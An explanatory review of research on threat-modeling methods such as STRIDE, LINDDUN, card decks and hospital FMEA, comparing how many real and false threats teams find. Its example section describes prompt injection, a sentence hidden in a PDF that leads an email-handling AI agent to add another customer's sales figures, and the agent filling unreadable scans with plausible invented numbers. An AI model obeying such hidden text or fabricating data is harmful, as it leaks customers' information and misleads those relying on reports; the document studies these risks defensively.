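# Do question-driven threat-modeling exercises find the failure modes of AI systems?

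## What is a question-driven threat-modeling exercise, and how can one tell whether it works?

Threat modeling is the practice of studying a system's design to work out what could go wrong, ideally before anyone builds or releases the system. It developed in software security, where a *threat* is a way someone could misuse or attack a system. Chemical engineers and hospital safety staff do similar work under other names, looking for *failure modes*, the specific ways a system or a step in a process can go wrong, with or without an attacker. Teams that deploy AI systems have borrowed from both traditions.

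In a question-driven exercise, one person or a team works through prepared questions about a system and writes down every threat or failure mode that comes to mind. The questions may be on a checklist or playing cards, or a facilitator may read them out. We call a question in any of these forms a *cue* rather than a prompt, because in AI a prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. The exercise works if the resulting list includes the failures that matter.

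### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, reduced the practice to four questions. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and then "What can go wrong?" The third question is "What are we going to do about it?", and the fourth asks whether the team did a good job. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains that he refined the wording between 2006 and 2014 and that small changes to it matter. Asking "What are we building?" instead of the first question would lead a team to analyze the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. "What can go wrong?" allows people without security vocabulary to take part and avoids a debate about what counts as a threat. The third question leaves room for accepting a risk or dropping a feature, which "How will we fix it?" would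 not.

Teams often answer the first question with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's users, processes and data stores and the data moving between them. The cues help with the second question. The fourth is the hardest to answer. According to Shostack, it began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found some threats and filed tickets for them. He later added softer questions, such as whether participants would do it again or recommend it to colleagues, and a long-term one, whether penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on itself), bug bounties and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems over the years. *What is threat modeling?*, by the group of practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto, phrases the fourth question as whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack sees some merit in that wording but thinks it draws attention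 away from the long term, since it is hard to say what "good enough" would be.

To find out whether the exercise worked, someone has to compare the team's list of failure modes with information from outside the exercise. A team can pass the mechanical check, enjoy the exercise and recommend it to others, and still miss a flaw that leaks its customers' data a year later.

### Three families of cue

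Category checklists are the oldest cues in software security. The best known is STRIDE, which two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, described in a 1999 memo. It stands for six categories: spoofing (impersonating another user or program), tampering (altering data or code without permission), repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure (exposing private data), denial of service (making the system unavailable to its users) and elevation of privilege (gaining access that the system should have refused).

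Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* describes a fixed rule for which categories apply to each type of element in the diagram. People and outside systems can be spoofed or can repudiate their actions. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories. For each pairing of element and category, the analyst goes through a tree of ready-made threats and crosses out those that the system's assumptions exclude.

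Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, with seven categories: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Under STRIDE it is a threat if users can deny what they did, while under LINDDUN it is a threat if an organization can prove it, so the same activity log is a safeguard under STRIDE and a danger under LINDDUN. LINDDUN predates the current wave of AI, and *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) proposes an extension on the ground that the original does not fully cover the privacy risks of generative models.

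Card decks turn such checklists into group games. Shostack invented the first of the well-known decks, Elevation of Privilege, while at Microsoft, and the company released it in 2010. The Norwegian energy company Equinor uses it to introduce developers without a security background to threat modeling. Equinor's *Extension* describes 74 cards in six suits, one for each STRIDE category, with rules that follow the card game Spades. Shostack (2014), in *Elevation of Privilege*, explains that the deck is four cards short of six full suits because nobody could think of a common enough threat for four of the low cards. The aces are the only cards for threats not listed in the deck. They all carry the same text, which credits the player with a new type of attack, meaning one that no other card clearly covers.

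LINDDUN GO, introduced by Wuyts, Sion and Joosen (2020), does the same for privacy. Full LINDDUN requires a good deal of privacy expertise and some practice in threat modeling. The card version is easier to use but somewhat less thorough, replacing the roughly 100 end points of LINDDUN's threat trees with 35 cards (33 in a 2024 redesign). Each card names a "hotspot", a place in the system where the threat can arise, and gives questions for deciding whether the threat applies, along with examples and consequences (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*). Players take turns drawing a card and discuss it together until the deck runs out, which typically takes several hours.

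Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer, published PLOT4ai, the deck made for AI, in 2022 after three years of research. It covered 86 threats, and each card has a question on one side and recommendations for reducing the risk on the other. Agile Stationery's *PLOT4ai*, the sales page for the printed edition, traces several of the deck's categories to LINDDUN GO. The deck came out seven months before ChatGPT. In *PLOT4AI 2.0*, Barberá (2025) presented a second version with over 138 threats, including some for generative models and AI agents. The OECD's *PLOT4AI* entry in its catalogue of AI tools lists eight domains: data governance, privacy, bias, safety and environmental impact, cybersecurity, ethics and fundamental rights, transparency, and accountability. These domains are much broader than STRIDE, and many of the threats can occur without an attacker.

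Guide words and what-if questions come from safety engineering. In the 1960s, chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one part of a plant, such as a pipe, states what it is meant to do, and combines that purpose with a short list of guide words: *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *part of*, *as well as*, *other than*. For "reverse" and "flow", the team asks what could send the liquid backwards and what would happen then. HAZOP is slow, and the structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, emerged as a quicker alternative. A facilitator goes through a process and asks "what if" questions about each step, using a few guide words if needed.

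The families differ in how much work they leave to the participants. A card usually describes a threat its designer already knew about, so the players only have to decide whether it applies to them. A guide word names only a kind of deviation, and the team has to think of the specific failure. One would expect cards to be better at spreading existing knowledge, and the results from guide words to depend more on who takes part.

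### An example: the agent that reads the mail

Suppose a firm sells market reports. Customers email the firm, often with PDF attachments. An AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as produce text) reads the emails and attachments, looks up the customer's records in the firm's database, and writes a report, which goes back to the customer.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a real system like this at a small or medium-sized company. Its diagram has 10 processes, three of which use a language model, along with 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Under STRIDE's rule, the processes produce 60 pairings of an element with a threat category, the stores 21, the flows 81 and the outside parties 4, for a total of 166. Each pairing has its own tree of possible threats, so even a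 fairly ordinary business application takes a long afternoon to work through.

One cue from each family can serve as an example. The STRIDE cue that pairs spoofing with the customer quickly brings to mind a fraudster who writes from a lookalike address and receives a report full of the real customer's data. This threat is real, but it has little to do with AI, since a human clerk could fall for the same trick.

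The King of the Elevation of Privilege suit in Shostack's deck concerns an attacker who injects a command that the system then runs with higher privileges. In the e-mail system, an attacker could hide a sentence in a PDF that tells the agent to add another customer's sales figures to the report. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*, meaning that the model treats text in its input data as an instruction. The card alone does not lead a team to this attack, because Shostack's explanation of it is about apostrophes and semicolons in program code, and the remedy is to convert the input into a standard form and then check it. A player who has heard of prompt injection will make the connection at once, but others may talk about database queries and write down a remedy that does not work here, because English has no standard form in which instructions look different from information.

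In a SWIFT session, the facilitator might ask, "What if the agent cannot read the attachment?" A participant might then remember that half the customers send crooked scans. The agent may fill the gaps with plausible numbers instead of stopping, and a customer may act on them. This failure involves no attacker, and none of STRIDE's six categories leads to it naturally, because each describes a kind of misuse.

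All three cues could still miss a slower failure, in which employees stop checking the reports after some months of good ones. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats people as parts of the system, targets such failures more directly.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well an exercise did. Both need a *reference list* of the threats or failures that the exercise ought to have found. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of the reference list that the exercise found. *Precision* is the share of the reported threats that are judged real. Some studies give the same information as counts. For example, Scandariato and colleagues counted overlooked and incorrect threats, and also measured how many valid threats a team produced per hour.

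Suppose the reference list for the e-mail agent has 20 threats, and the team reports 15, of which 8 are on the list. Recall is then 8/20, or 40 percent. Suppose also that independent judges find that 4 of the other 7 are mistaken and 3 are real but missing from the list. Precision is then 11/15, or 73 percent. A scorer who accepted only threats on the list would have put it at 8/15, or 53 percent. The 3 new threats should be added to the list, which then has 23, and recall rises to 11/23, or 48 percent, even though the team's answer is the same.

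Suppose the system has another 17 real threats that neither the team nor the list-makers thought of. True recall would then be 11/40, about 28 percent. No study can compute that figure directly, so published recall is always measured against somebody's list.

A team can easily raise one of the two numbers while lowering the other. If it listed all 166 pairings as threats, it would miss few attacks but overwhelm its colleagues with false threats. An early Microsoft prototype worked much like this. Scandariato and colleagues report that it generated a very long list of threats, which the user had to prune by hand, and that its replacement does not generate threats.

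Scorers also have to judge what counts as a match, such as whether a team that writes "hackers could trick the AI" has found prompt injection through attachments. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues gave no credit for unclear matches, and a more generous scorer would have reported higher coverage from the same sessions. The plain numbers also don't account for severity. In the invented case, missing prompt injection lowers recall by 5 points, as much as missing the most trivial item on the list.

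An exercise can find real threats that are of no use to anyone. In *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy writes that when clients work with the published AI threat catalogues, their engineers keep finding things they already knew or could not act on, and then lose interest in continuing. Dandy works for Shostack's consultancy, which promotes a shorter list of its own (PHANTOM-B, small enough for a wallet card), and so has an interest in making this complaint. Still, it identifies a problem that precision does not measure, because all of those findings would count as correct.

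### Where the reference list comes from

Since everything depends on the list, its origin matters more than the second decimal of any result. Researchers have used four kinds.

*A published catalogue* takes the least effort to use. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues scored three methods against the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in systems that use large language models, published by the nonprofit OWASP. Anyone can check such a score, but a catalogue cannot contain threats that nobody knew about when it was published. PLOT4ai illustrates how quickly a catalogue can become outdated. Even if all 86 of its original threats survived into version 2.0, a team that had found every one of them in 2022 would have covered at most 62 percent of the newer list. A catalogue can also favor a method that draws on related material. ThreatFinderAI, one of the three methods, takes threats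 from another OWASP publication, so some agreement with the Top 10 is to be expected. Broad entries raise every method's score, because one example of data poisoning is enough to get credit for the whole category.

*An experts' list* is specific to the system being analyzed. *Designing Privacy-aware Internet of Things Applications* (2017) reports that LINDDUN's makers evaluated it by asking three privacy experts to analyze a smart electricity grid independently, from their own expertise, and then checking the results for important threats that the method lacked. Independence matters because experts trained on the same checklist would tend to share its gaps, and that alone would make recall look high. The comparison can also understate performance, because a strict scorer marks a real threat as false if a newcomer finds it but the experts missed it. Three experts are also few, and a different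 three might well have written a different list.

Testing an exercise on *planted or already known flaws* removes the doubt about whether an item on the list is real. Langthaler and colleagues designed two versions of a charging station for electric cars. In one, households' electricity readings, with identifiers attached, go to an outside forecasting company. The LINDDUN GO session found this built-in weakness and some threats that the researchers had not foreseen. They name completeness as one of the method's main advantages, but one planted flaw is little support for that. The cards turned up the same linking threats in both versions. These threats counted as a problem only in the version with the outside company, because the researchers had decided when they drew the diagram that this company was less trustworthy. People who plant a flaw, or who know about an old one, can easily give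 it away in how they describe the system. They also plant only flaws they can imagine, which leaves out the ones that worry people most about new technology.

*Incidents that later happened* are the most persuasive, since nobody in the study chose them, and they come closest to Shostack's long-term version of the fourth question. But they have different gaps. An incident is reported only if someone notices it, and invented figures in a market report may reach a customer without anyone noticing. Rare failures may not occur during the study. The most awkward gap is that a successful exercise prevents the incidents that would have confirmed its findings. If the team finds the prompt injection threat and the firm cuts off the agent's access to other customers' records, the attack fails and no report is written. The team's best finding then looks like a false alarm when checked against the incident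 log, and the firm would have scored better by ignoring the warning.

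## How many real threats do people find with a security checklist, and how many false ones?

Most of the figures on this question come from experiments in which students applied STRIDE to a system they knew from its documentation. When Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen ran the first of these at KU Leuven, Microsoft was using STRIDE on all its products, but no one had published figures on how well it worked.

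### The procedure, step by step

The analyst first draws a context diagram, which shows the whole system as one process surrounded by its users and outside parties. The analyst then splits that process into parts until the diagram shows where data travels and where it is stored. One split is usually enough. While drawing, the analyst also writes down the security assumptions, such as whether users have to log in and whether an attacker could listen in on the connections.

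Mapping the elements to the six categories then takes little judgment, since STRIDE's fixed rule determines the pairings. The analyst needs more judgment in the third step, which is to work through the *threat tree* for each pairing. A tree has a general threat at its root, such as tampering with a data flow, and specific ways of carrying it out at its leaves. The handbook that the KU Leuven students used has 12 trees, some of which refer to one another. One leaf, for example, describes a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between two parties who believe they have a secure connection. Under a written assumption that the connections are unencrypted, the analyst should cross out that leaf.

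The last step is to document each threat. STRIDE has no set format for this, so the students wrote *misuse cases*, which are short, structured descriptions of what an attacker would do and where the system could prevent or detect the attack.

Going through every leaf for every element produces a long list, which averaged 214 threats for the diagrams in the KU Leuven study. The handbook therefore allows *reduction*, which means an analyst who has described eavesdropping on one data flow need not repeat it for the others.

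### What ten teams found and missed

The main study took place over two years and involved 41 final-year master's students in computer science, working in ten teams of three to five. They analyzed a digital publishing system from a research project with European newspaper publishers. Journalists use the system to file stories, advertisers to place ads and subscribers to read the result. The documentation was about 50 pages long, and teams could limit their analysis to one part of the system. They had to assume that it had no login, logging or encryption. The students had three lectures of two and a half hours, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. Roughly half of their course grade depended on such projects. Two of the researchers decided which leaves applied to the system and then scored the reports independently. They disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260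 reported threats.

Scandariato and colleagues report that, on average, a team found 21.1 real threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 false ones. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. One exceptional team raised the average recall. The median recall, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.26.

The researchers counted these misses against the catalogue the teams had available. A miss was a leaf that applied to the system but for which the team gave no example anywhere in its report. A team could get credit for a leaf by seeing that it applied and describing one instance, without having to think of a new attack. Most teams failed to do this for most of the roughly 60 leaves that applied.

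The researchers looked for a pattern in the threats teams missed in two categories, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They thought the number of threats had overwhelmed the students, as the trees for these categories have up to 16 and 20 leaves. In denial of service, teams missed almost three threats for every one they found.

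The scoring rules also counted a threat as real only if the scorers could clearly relate it to a leaf in the catalogue. This probably made little difference for a newspaper website, but it would for the e-mail agent in the previous section. The handbook dates from 2006, so a team that reported instructions hidden in a PDF might well have had a real threat scored as a false positive. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures how thoroughly people work through a list of familiar threats, and is weak evidence of whether they would notice an unfamiliar one in an AI system.

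Teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours on the task, about half of it on documentation. Counting only the time spent looking for threats, they found 1.8 real threats an hour. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats, and neither did teams with larger diagrams.

Results varied widely between teams. Team 9 found 53 real threats and missed only 2, though it also reported 15 false ones, more than any other team. Team 10 found 8, missed 52 and reported 7 false ones. Neither diagram size nor team size clearly explains the gap. Team 9 had five members and a diagram with just seven elements, but team 8 also had five members and found 16 threats, and team 10's diagram had only ten elements. Ten teams are too few to settle the cause. Team 9's result does show that students could find nearly all the threats in the catalogue within the limits of the course, so the method allows much better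 results than the low average.

The students rated two steps of STRIDE, drawing the diagram and mapping its elements, as easy, and the other two as normal in difficulty. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81. These teams may have had a better idea of how much there was to find. Most students seemed unaware of how many threats they had missed, and the researchers confirmed this impression when they discussed the results at the final exams. A team's sense that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that it has. This is a weakness in the softer versions of Shostack's fourth question, which rely on what participants think of the session.

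In the third year, 16 more students in four teams analyzed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, more than three times as many as in the earlier diagrams, and they spent about 74 hours per team, nearly three times as long. Precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.31. This is weak evidence because there were only four teams and one scorer, but it suggests that the earlier result did not depend on the system's lack of defenses.

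The same four teams' requirements before and after the STRIDE analysis give some idea of what the checklist contributed. Before the analysis, they had written requirements for login and access control. But every team assumed that some form of login existed, although the assignment explicitly asked for login requirements, and none said what made a customer "authenticated". After the analysis, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. They also considered how customers could tell the real publisher from a scam. An exercise can therefore turn up things a team had overlooked even when it misses two thirds of its own catalogue, though there was no comparison group, and a second look without any checklist might have helped too.

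### One element at a time, or two

In the version of STRIDE described so far, the analyst considers each element on its own. In the other version, the analyst looks for threats that arise in interactions between elements, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway. Shostack described the first as the simpler version for beginners and wrote that both lead to the same number of threats.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested this with 110 master's students in software engineering. They assigned 14 teams to the element version and 13 to the interaction version. All teams analyzed a home monitoring system whose smoke or temperature sensors report through a gateway to a cloud service. The students had worked on this system throughout their course and had four hours of training and a supervised four-hour lab. Tuma (2021) reprints the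 experiment in full in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*.

The element teams found 14.3 real threats on average, missed 8.8 and reported 14.2 false ones. The interaction teams found 11.6, missed 11.8 and reported 15 false ones. Average precision was 0.60 in both groups. Recall was 0.62 for the element version and 0.49 for the interaction version, the only significant difference among the three main measures. Tuma suggests that recall may have been lower with the interaction version because its documentation is more complicated or because its users tended to draw larger diagrams.

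Teams in the second study found fewer threats than those in the first. Their recall was higher (0.62 compared with 0.36) because their reference lists were much shorter, with about 23 threats per team instead of about 60. Tuma drew up a separate list for each team's diagram, using a newer edition of STRIDE, and cautions against comparing the two studies directly. The reported rates of 1.8 and 4.35 real threats an hour aren't directly comparable either, because the first study added up the hours of all team members, while the second measured the time that a team of about four spent in the lab. Per person, the second study's rate is only about one threat an hour, compared with 1.8 in the first.

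Most of these students thought that 50 to 75 percent of their threats were correct, which was about right, and they were a little less confident about completeness. The unawareness that Scandariato and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable, though fewer than half of the students guessed their recall correctly.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students on the same home monitoring system. The students mostly worked in pairs, learned the method from videos and had about two hours for the analysis. They found far fewer real threats than participants in the original experiment. Average precision was 0.40 for the element version and 0.43 for the interaction version. This time the interaction teams did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The study did not count missed threats, so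 it could not check the original's only significant result.

| Experiment | Version | Real | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | Element | 21.1 | 4.9 | 38.7 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Element | 14.3 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Interaction | 11.6 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Element | 5.3 | 11.3 | not counted | 0.40 | not measured |
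| Mbaka and Tuma | Interaction | 5.9 | 9.5 | not counted | 0.43 | not measured |

*Averages per team.*

The choice between the two versions seems to matter less than who scores the results and against what list. A recall of 0.62 in one paper and 0.36 in another therefore does not show that the method has improved.

LINDDUN, the privacy counterpart of STRIDE, seems to share its main weakness, which is that analysts miss threats. Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen (2014), in *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology*, ran three studies of the method and called the results encouraging overall. But Wuyts (2015), in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*, lists low completeness among its shortcomings and proposes that analysts use the table of elements and categories as a checklist to find more threats. The STRIDE results give some reason to doubt this remedy, because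 the students at KU Leuven had to hand in such a table with their reports and still missed most of the threats.

### What makes a threat "false"

Some false threats come from misunderstanding a category. In the first study, repudiation was the only category in which teams reported about as many false threats as real ones. Many descriptions were too vague for the scorers to tell how the attack would work. In other cases, the students misinterpreted the security assumptions. For instance, the system kept no logs, so checklist items about attacks on logs did not apply.

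Students also had trouble with threats deep inside the system. Tuma found that teams did best on data flows that cross a *trust boundary*, a line in the diagram between parts with different levels of privilege. There they found familiar attacks, such as phishing and stolen passwords. They made more mistakes about processes and data stores. To tamper with a database inside the boundary, an attacker first has to get past the access controls, and explaining how requires more security knowledge and clear assumptions. Most teams wrote down few assumptions or none. Many of the threats they attributed to insiders, such as employees, were unrealistic.

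The checklist also encourages people to invent threats. Its table pairs elements with categories so that people don't skip a combination, but this can make an empty cell look like unfinished work. Some students made up threats to fill every cell. Tuma calls this fabrication and gives it and misuse of the reduction rule as the two main reasons for duplicates, which made up about 30 percent of all reported threats.

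In the replication, some of the threats counted as false were only documented incorrectly. A threat counted as false if the pair had assigned it to the wrong category or left out the description or the assumption, even if the danger was real. One pair handed in 70 threats, of which 63 counted as false, almost half of the false threats in its group. The drop in precision from 0.81 to about 0.40 over the three experiments therefore reflects stricter rules as well as shorter sessions and smaller teams, and nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

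### The cost of a long list

A false threat takes time to document, even before anyone checks it. In the first study, teams spent about half of the 25.1 hours documenting an average of 26 threats, or nearly half an hour per threat. At that rate, the average team spent more than two hours writing up attacks that could not happen.

Someone then has to separate the real threats from the false ones, and none of these experiments measured how long that takes. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per threat. The average list from the first study would take six and a half hours and yield 21 real threats, about 18 minutes for each. The list of 70 would take seventeen and a half hours and yield 7, or two and a half hours for each. A development team might reasonably stop reading a list like that, and would then miss real threats.

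Productivity measures count only the real threats, so they leave out the work that false ones create. The fastest pair in the replication found 10 real threats in 55 minutes, three times the average hourly rate for its group, but it also reported 30 false ones that someone else would have had to sort out. Automated tools make the problem worse because they can generate irrelevant threats in bulk. Legien (2026), in *A Methodology for Systematically Including Semantic Information in Threat Modeling and Analysis*, calls this "threat explosion" and notes that a professional has to deal with every item.

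### Can people tell real threats from false ones?

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, ran a pilot in which 41 master's students tried to tell real security threats from bogus ones. The students received descriptions of two routine tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many machines. Each description came with five real threats and five bogus ones. Some students also received a data flow diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had both and some had neither.

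| Aids | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with the language model accepted more real threats and more false ones. Those with both aids accepted most of the threats they saw and could barely tell real from false. All the students with access to the model followed the first advice it gave, and nearly all of them were new to security or had only attended some lectures. With about ten students per group, the differences are uncertain. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how novices treat advice than of how good the advice would be today.

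Even without aids, the students threw out about a quarter of the real threats. Sorting thus improves precision but lowers recall. From a list of 100 threats of which 40 are real, similar to the precision in the replication, people who sorted as well as the group without aids would keep about 30 real threats and 19 false ones. If they sorted like the group with both aids, they would keep 32 real threats and 44 false ones, a mixture hardly better than the original. These numbers are only a rough guide, because researchers wrote the false threats in the pilot, and students' own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

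One of the bogus threats was that an attacker without an account could submit code to the GitHub repository. The researchers considered this false because GitHub lets owners set protection rules that block such changes. Someone who doesn't know about these rules, or whether the owner has turned them on, can't tell whether the threat is real by thinking harder about the attack.

A data flow diagram doesn't supply that kind of information. In a position paper, van den Berghe, Joosen and their co-authors at KU Leuven argue that these diagrams represent security measures poorly and have similar gaps for data, levels of detail and how a system is deployed. This may be why diagrams have not helped people sort real threats from fabricated ones. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed the pilot with a larger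 experiment on diagrams alone, with 98 students in two countries. When students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they sorted the threats. The students still considered the data flow diagrams more useful.

### Do results from students apply to practitioners?

These figures may not apply to developers working on their own product, because they all come from students working on systems they had never built or run. A developer who is unsure whether a service checks passwords can look at the code or ask a colleague, while a student has to guess from the documentation. Scandariato and colleagues defend the use of students by citing research in which students performed about as well as professionals, but that research concerned choosing requirements and estimating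 project times, which are rather different skills from finding threats.

The objection is strongest for false threats. Many of the errors came from gaps in knowledge, such as not understanding repudiation or not knowing how an insider could get around access controls, and experienced people should make fewer of them. Students also have a reason to pad their lists if they think a longer list will earn a better grade. Mbaka and Tuma graded only participation in their replication to avoid this, but precision was still low.

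Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the missed threats. The students in the first study had the relevant threats in a book in front of them, so lack of knowledge explains only part of their low recall. The greater difficulty seems to have been the number of items to work through, which professionals also face, usually with less time. The students also had seven and a half hours of lectures, while most practitioners at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training, according to a 2008 account by Shostack.

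*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, in case studies at two companies. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. Both methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but participants using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. The student experiments would not have detected this difference because they weighted every threat equally.

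## Do hazard workshops foresee the incidents that later happen?

The students in the STRIDE experiments analyzed systems they had never run, and researchers scored their answers against a catalogue or a list the researchers had made themselves. Hospitals offer a better field test. The doctors, nurses and pharmacists who carry out a process every day meet to list what could go wrong with it, and the same wards file a report when something does. Their list can then be checked against the incident database. Hospitals also repeat the same process hundreds of times a year, so failures accumulate quickly enough to count.

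Three research groups have compared the hazards listed in workshops with the incidents reported later. In each case, roughly six in ten of the reported incidents were of a kind the workshop had listed.

### How a hospital team runs an FMEA

All three groups used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals have borrowed from the aerospace and car industries since the early 1990s. The hospital chooses a high-risk process and brings together people from the professions involved. They draw the process as a flowchart and ask how each step could fail, why, and with what effect on the patient. The team then gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and *detectability*. A high detectability score means staff would probably not notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. The team recommends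 changes, usually starting with the failures with the highest numbers.

The main cue is the question of how a step could fail. As with a guide word, the team has to think of the specific failure.

### Three comparisons with incident reports

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English hospital trust. Both teams analyzed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Each team listed 50 possible failures, according to the thesis behind the paper, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010). The trust's database held 52 incidents involving these drugs from January 2006 to January 2009. Of these, 22 met the study's criteria, and 13 of those were of types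 that the teams had listed.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compares a team's list of failure modes for lung radiotherapy at a British cancer center with the incidents staff reported. Gilmore, a physicist, facilitated the exercise and drafted 34 failure modes from older risk assessments and personal knowledge of the process. The rest of the team, including oncologists, physicists and radiographers, scored the draft individually. They then met for two hours, removed two failure modes and added four. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. Over two years, the center treated 750 such patients and staff reported 38 relevant incidents, of which 25 matched a failure mode on the list. Because 32 of the 36 final entries came from Gilmore's draft, the study largely tests what one experienced person could foresee.

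Gilmore and Rowbottom compare their result with that of *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015), which examined treatment planning for a form of radiotherapy that delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses. The workshop in that study listed 63 failure modes and anticipated 20 of the 33 near misses in the department's records for the same process. It missed the other 13, or 39 percent of the reported events. Yang and colleagues put the share of failures that FMEA missed at 17 percent, but they divided the 13 missed events by 76, a total that includes 43 failures found only by the workshop.

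| Study | Process | Failure modes listed | Incidents compared | Incidents of a listed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 50 per team | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of high-dose radiotherapy | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |

These results are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because many of the incidents happened before the workshops. Yang and colleagues used historical reports. Shebl and colleagues date their workshops to 2009, so the incidents they used had already happened. Participants may have remembered some of them or heard about them from colleagues, which would raise the score. The timing also makes the misses more striking, since the teams left out kinds of failure that had already occurred in their own hospitals.

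Shebl's thesis comes closer to a real forecast. After the workshops, Shebl followed 109 patients on the two antibiotics for 26 days, using laboratory results and drug charts. Both teams had listed staff failing to act on a blood test because they could not interpret it. One team had expected this kind of failure every week, and the other once every year or two. In that time, the laboratory telephoned a ward about very high vancomycin levels in one patient. She stayed on the drug for five days before doctors diagnosed kidney failure and stopped it. The workshops had therefore foreseen at least one serious failure. But Shebl looked only for failures already on the teams' lists, so the follow-up could not reveal any they had missed.

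The hospital teams were also analyzing routines they had followed for years, an advantage many AI teams lack. People preparing to deploy a new AI system have fewer past failures to remember and might well do worse.

### What the teams left out

Seven of the nine incidents that the antibiotic teams missed were omitted doses. In the other two, someone had written the wrong route on the drug chart. Omitted doses were also the most common type of incident in the trust's reports on these drugs.

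The radiotherapy list had a similar gap. Of the 13 incidents missing from it, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff failed to take a required weekly image. In another, nobody told a patient that the purpose of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered rare and unpredictable. Delays are familiar to hospital staff and patients, and only the software fault seems hard to foresee.

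Gilmore and Rowbottom say their discussions focused on people doing the wrong thing and paid less attention to people doing nothing or acting late. They suspect the scoring contributed to this. A delay rarely causes a measurable injury, so it is hard to score for severity, and a team that expects to score everything may not think of it. They suggest asking, for every step, what ensures that it happens. Safety engineers have long had a prompt for this in HAZOP studies, where the first guide word is usually *no*. The prompt "no dose" would have covered most of what the antibiotic teams missed.

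Some of these misses depend on how strictly one matches incidents to the list. Both antibiotic teams had written down that the drug might be out of stock, that the patient might have no cannula (the tube through which the drug enters the vein) and that nobody might tell the nurse about a new prescription. Any of these can lead to an omitted dose. If all seven omitted doses had such causes, looser matching could have raised the result from 13 to 20 out of 22. The radiotherapy list had broad entries, which are easier to match. "Planner produces undeliverable plan" counted as one failure mode, so a reported incident with any of its many possible causes would match it. The three results may therefore all be close to 60 percent partly by coincidence.

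Few of the incidents did any harm. Staff rated those in the antibiotic study as causing no harm or minor harm, and no patient was harmed in the lung radiotherapy study. All the events in Yang and colleagues' study were near misses, and the 13 that the workshop had not anticipated were significantly less severe than the failures it had listed. However, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract of the same study, reports that three of the 13 had ratings of "severe" or "critical" in the incident system. With so few serious cases, these studies can't show whether workshops foresee disasters, which may not occur even once in two or three years at a single hospital.

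### How far can one trust the incident reports?

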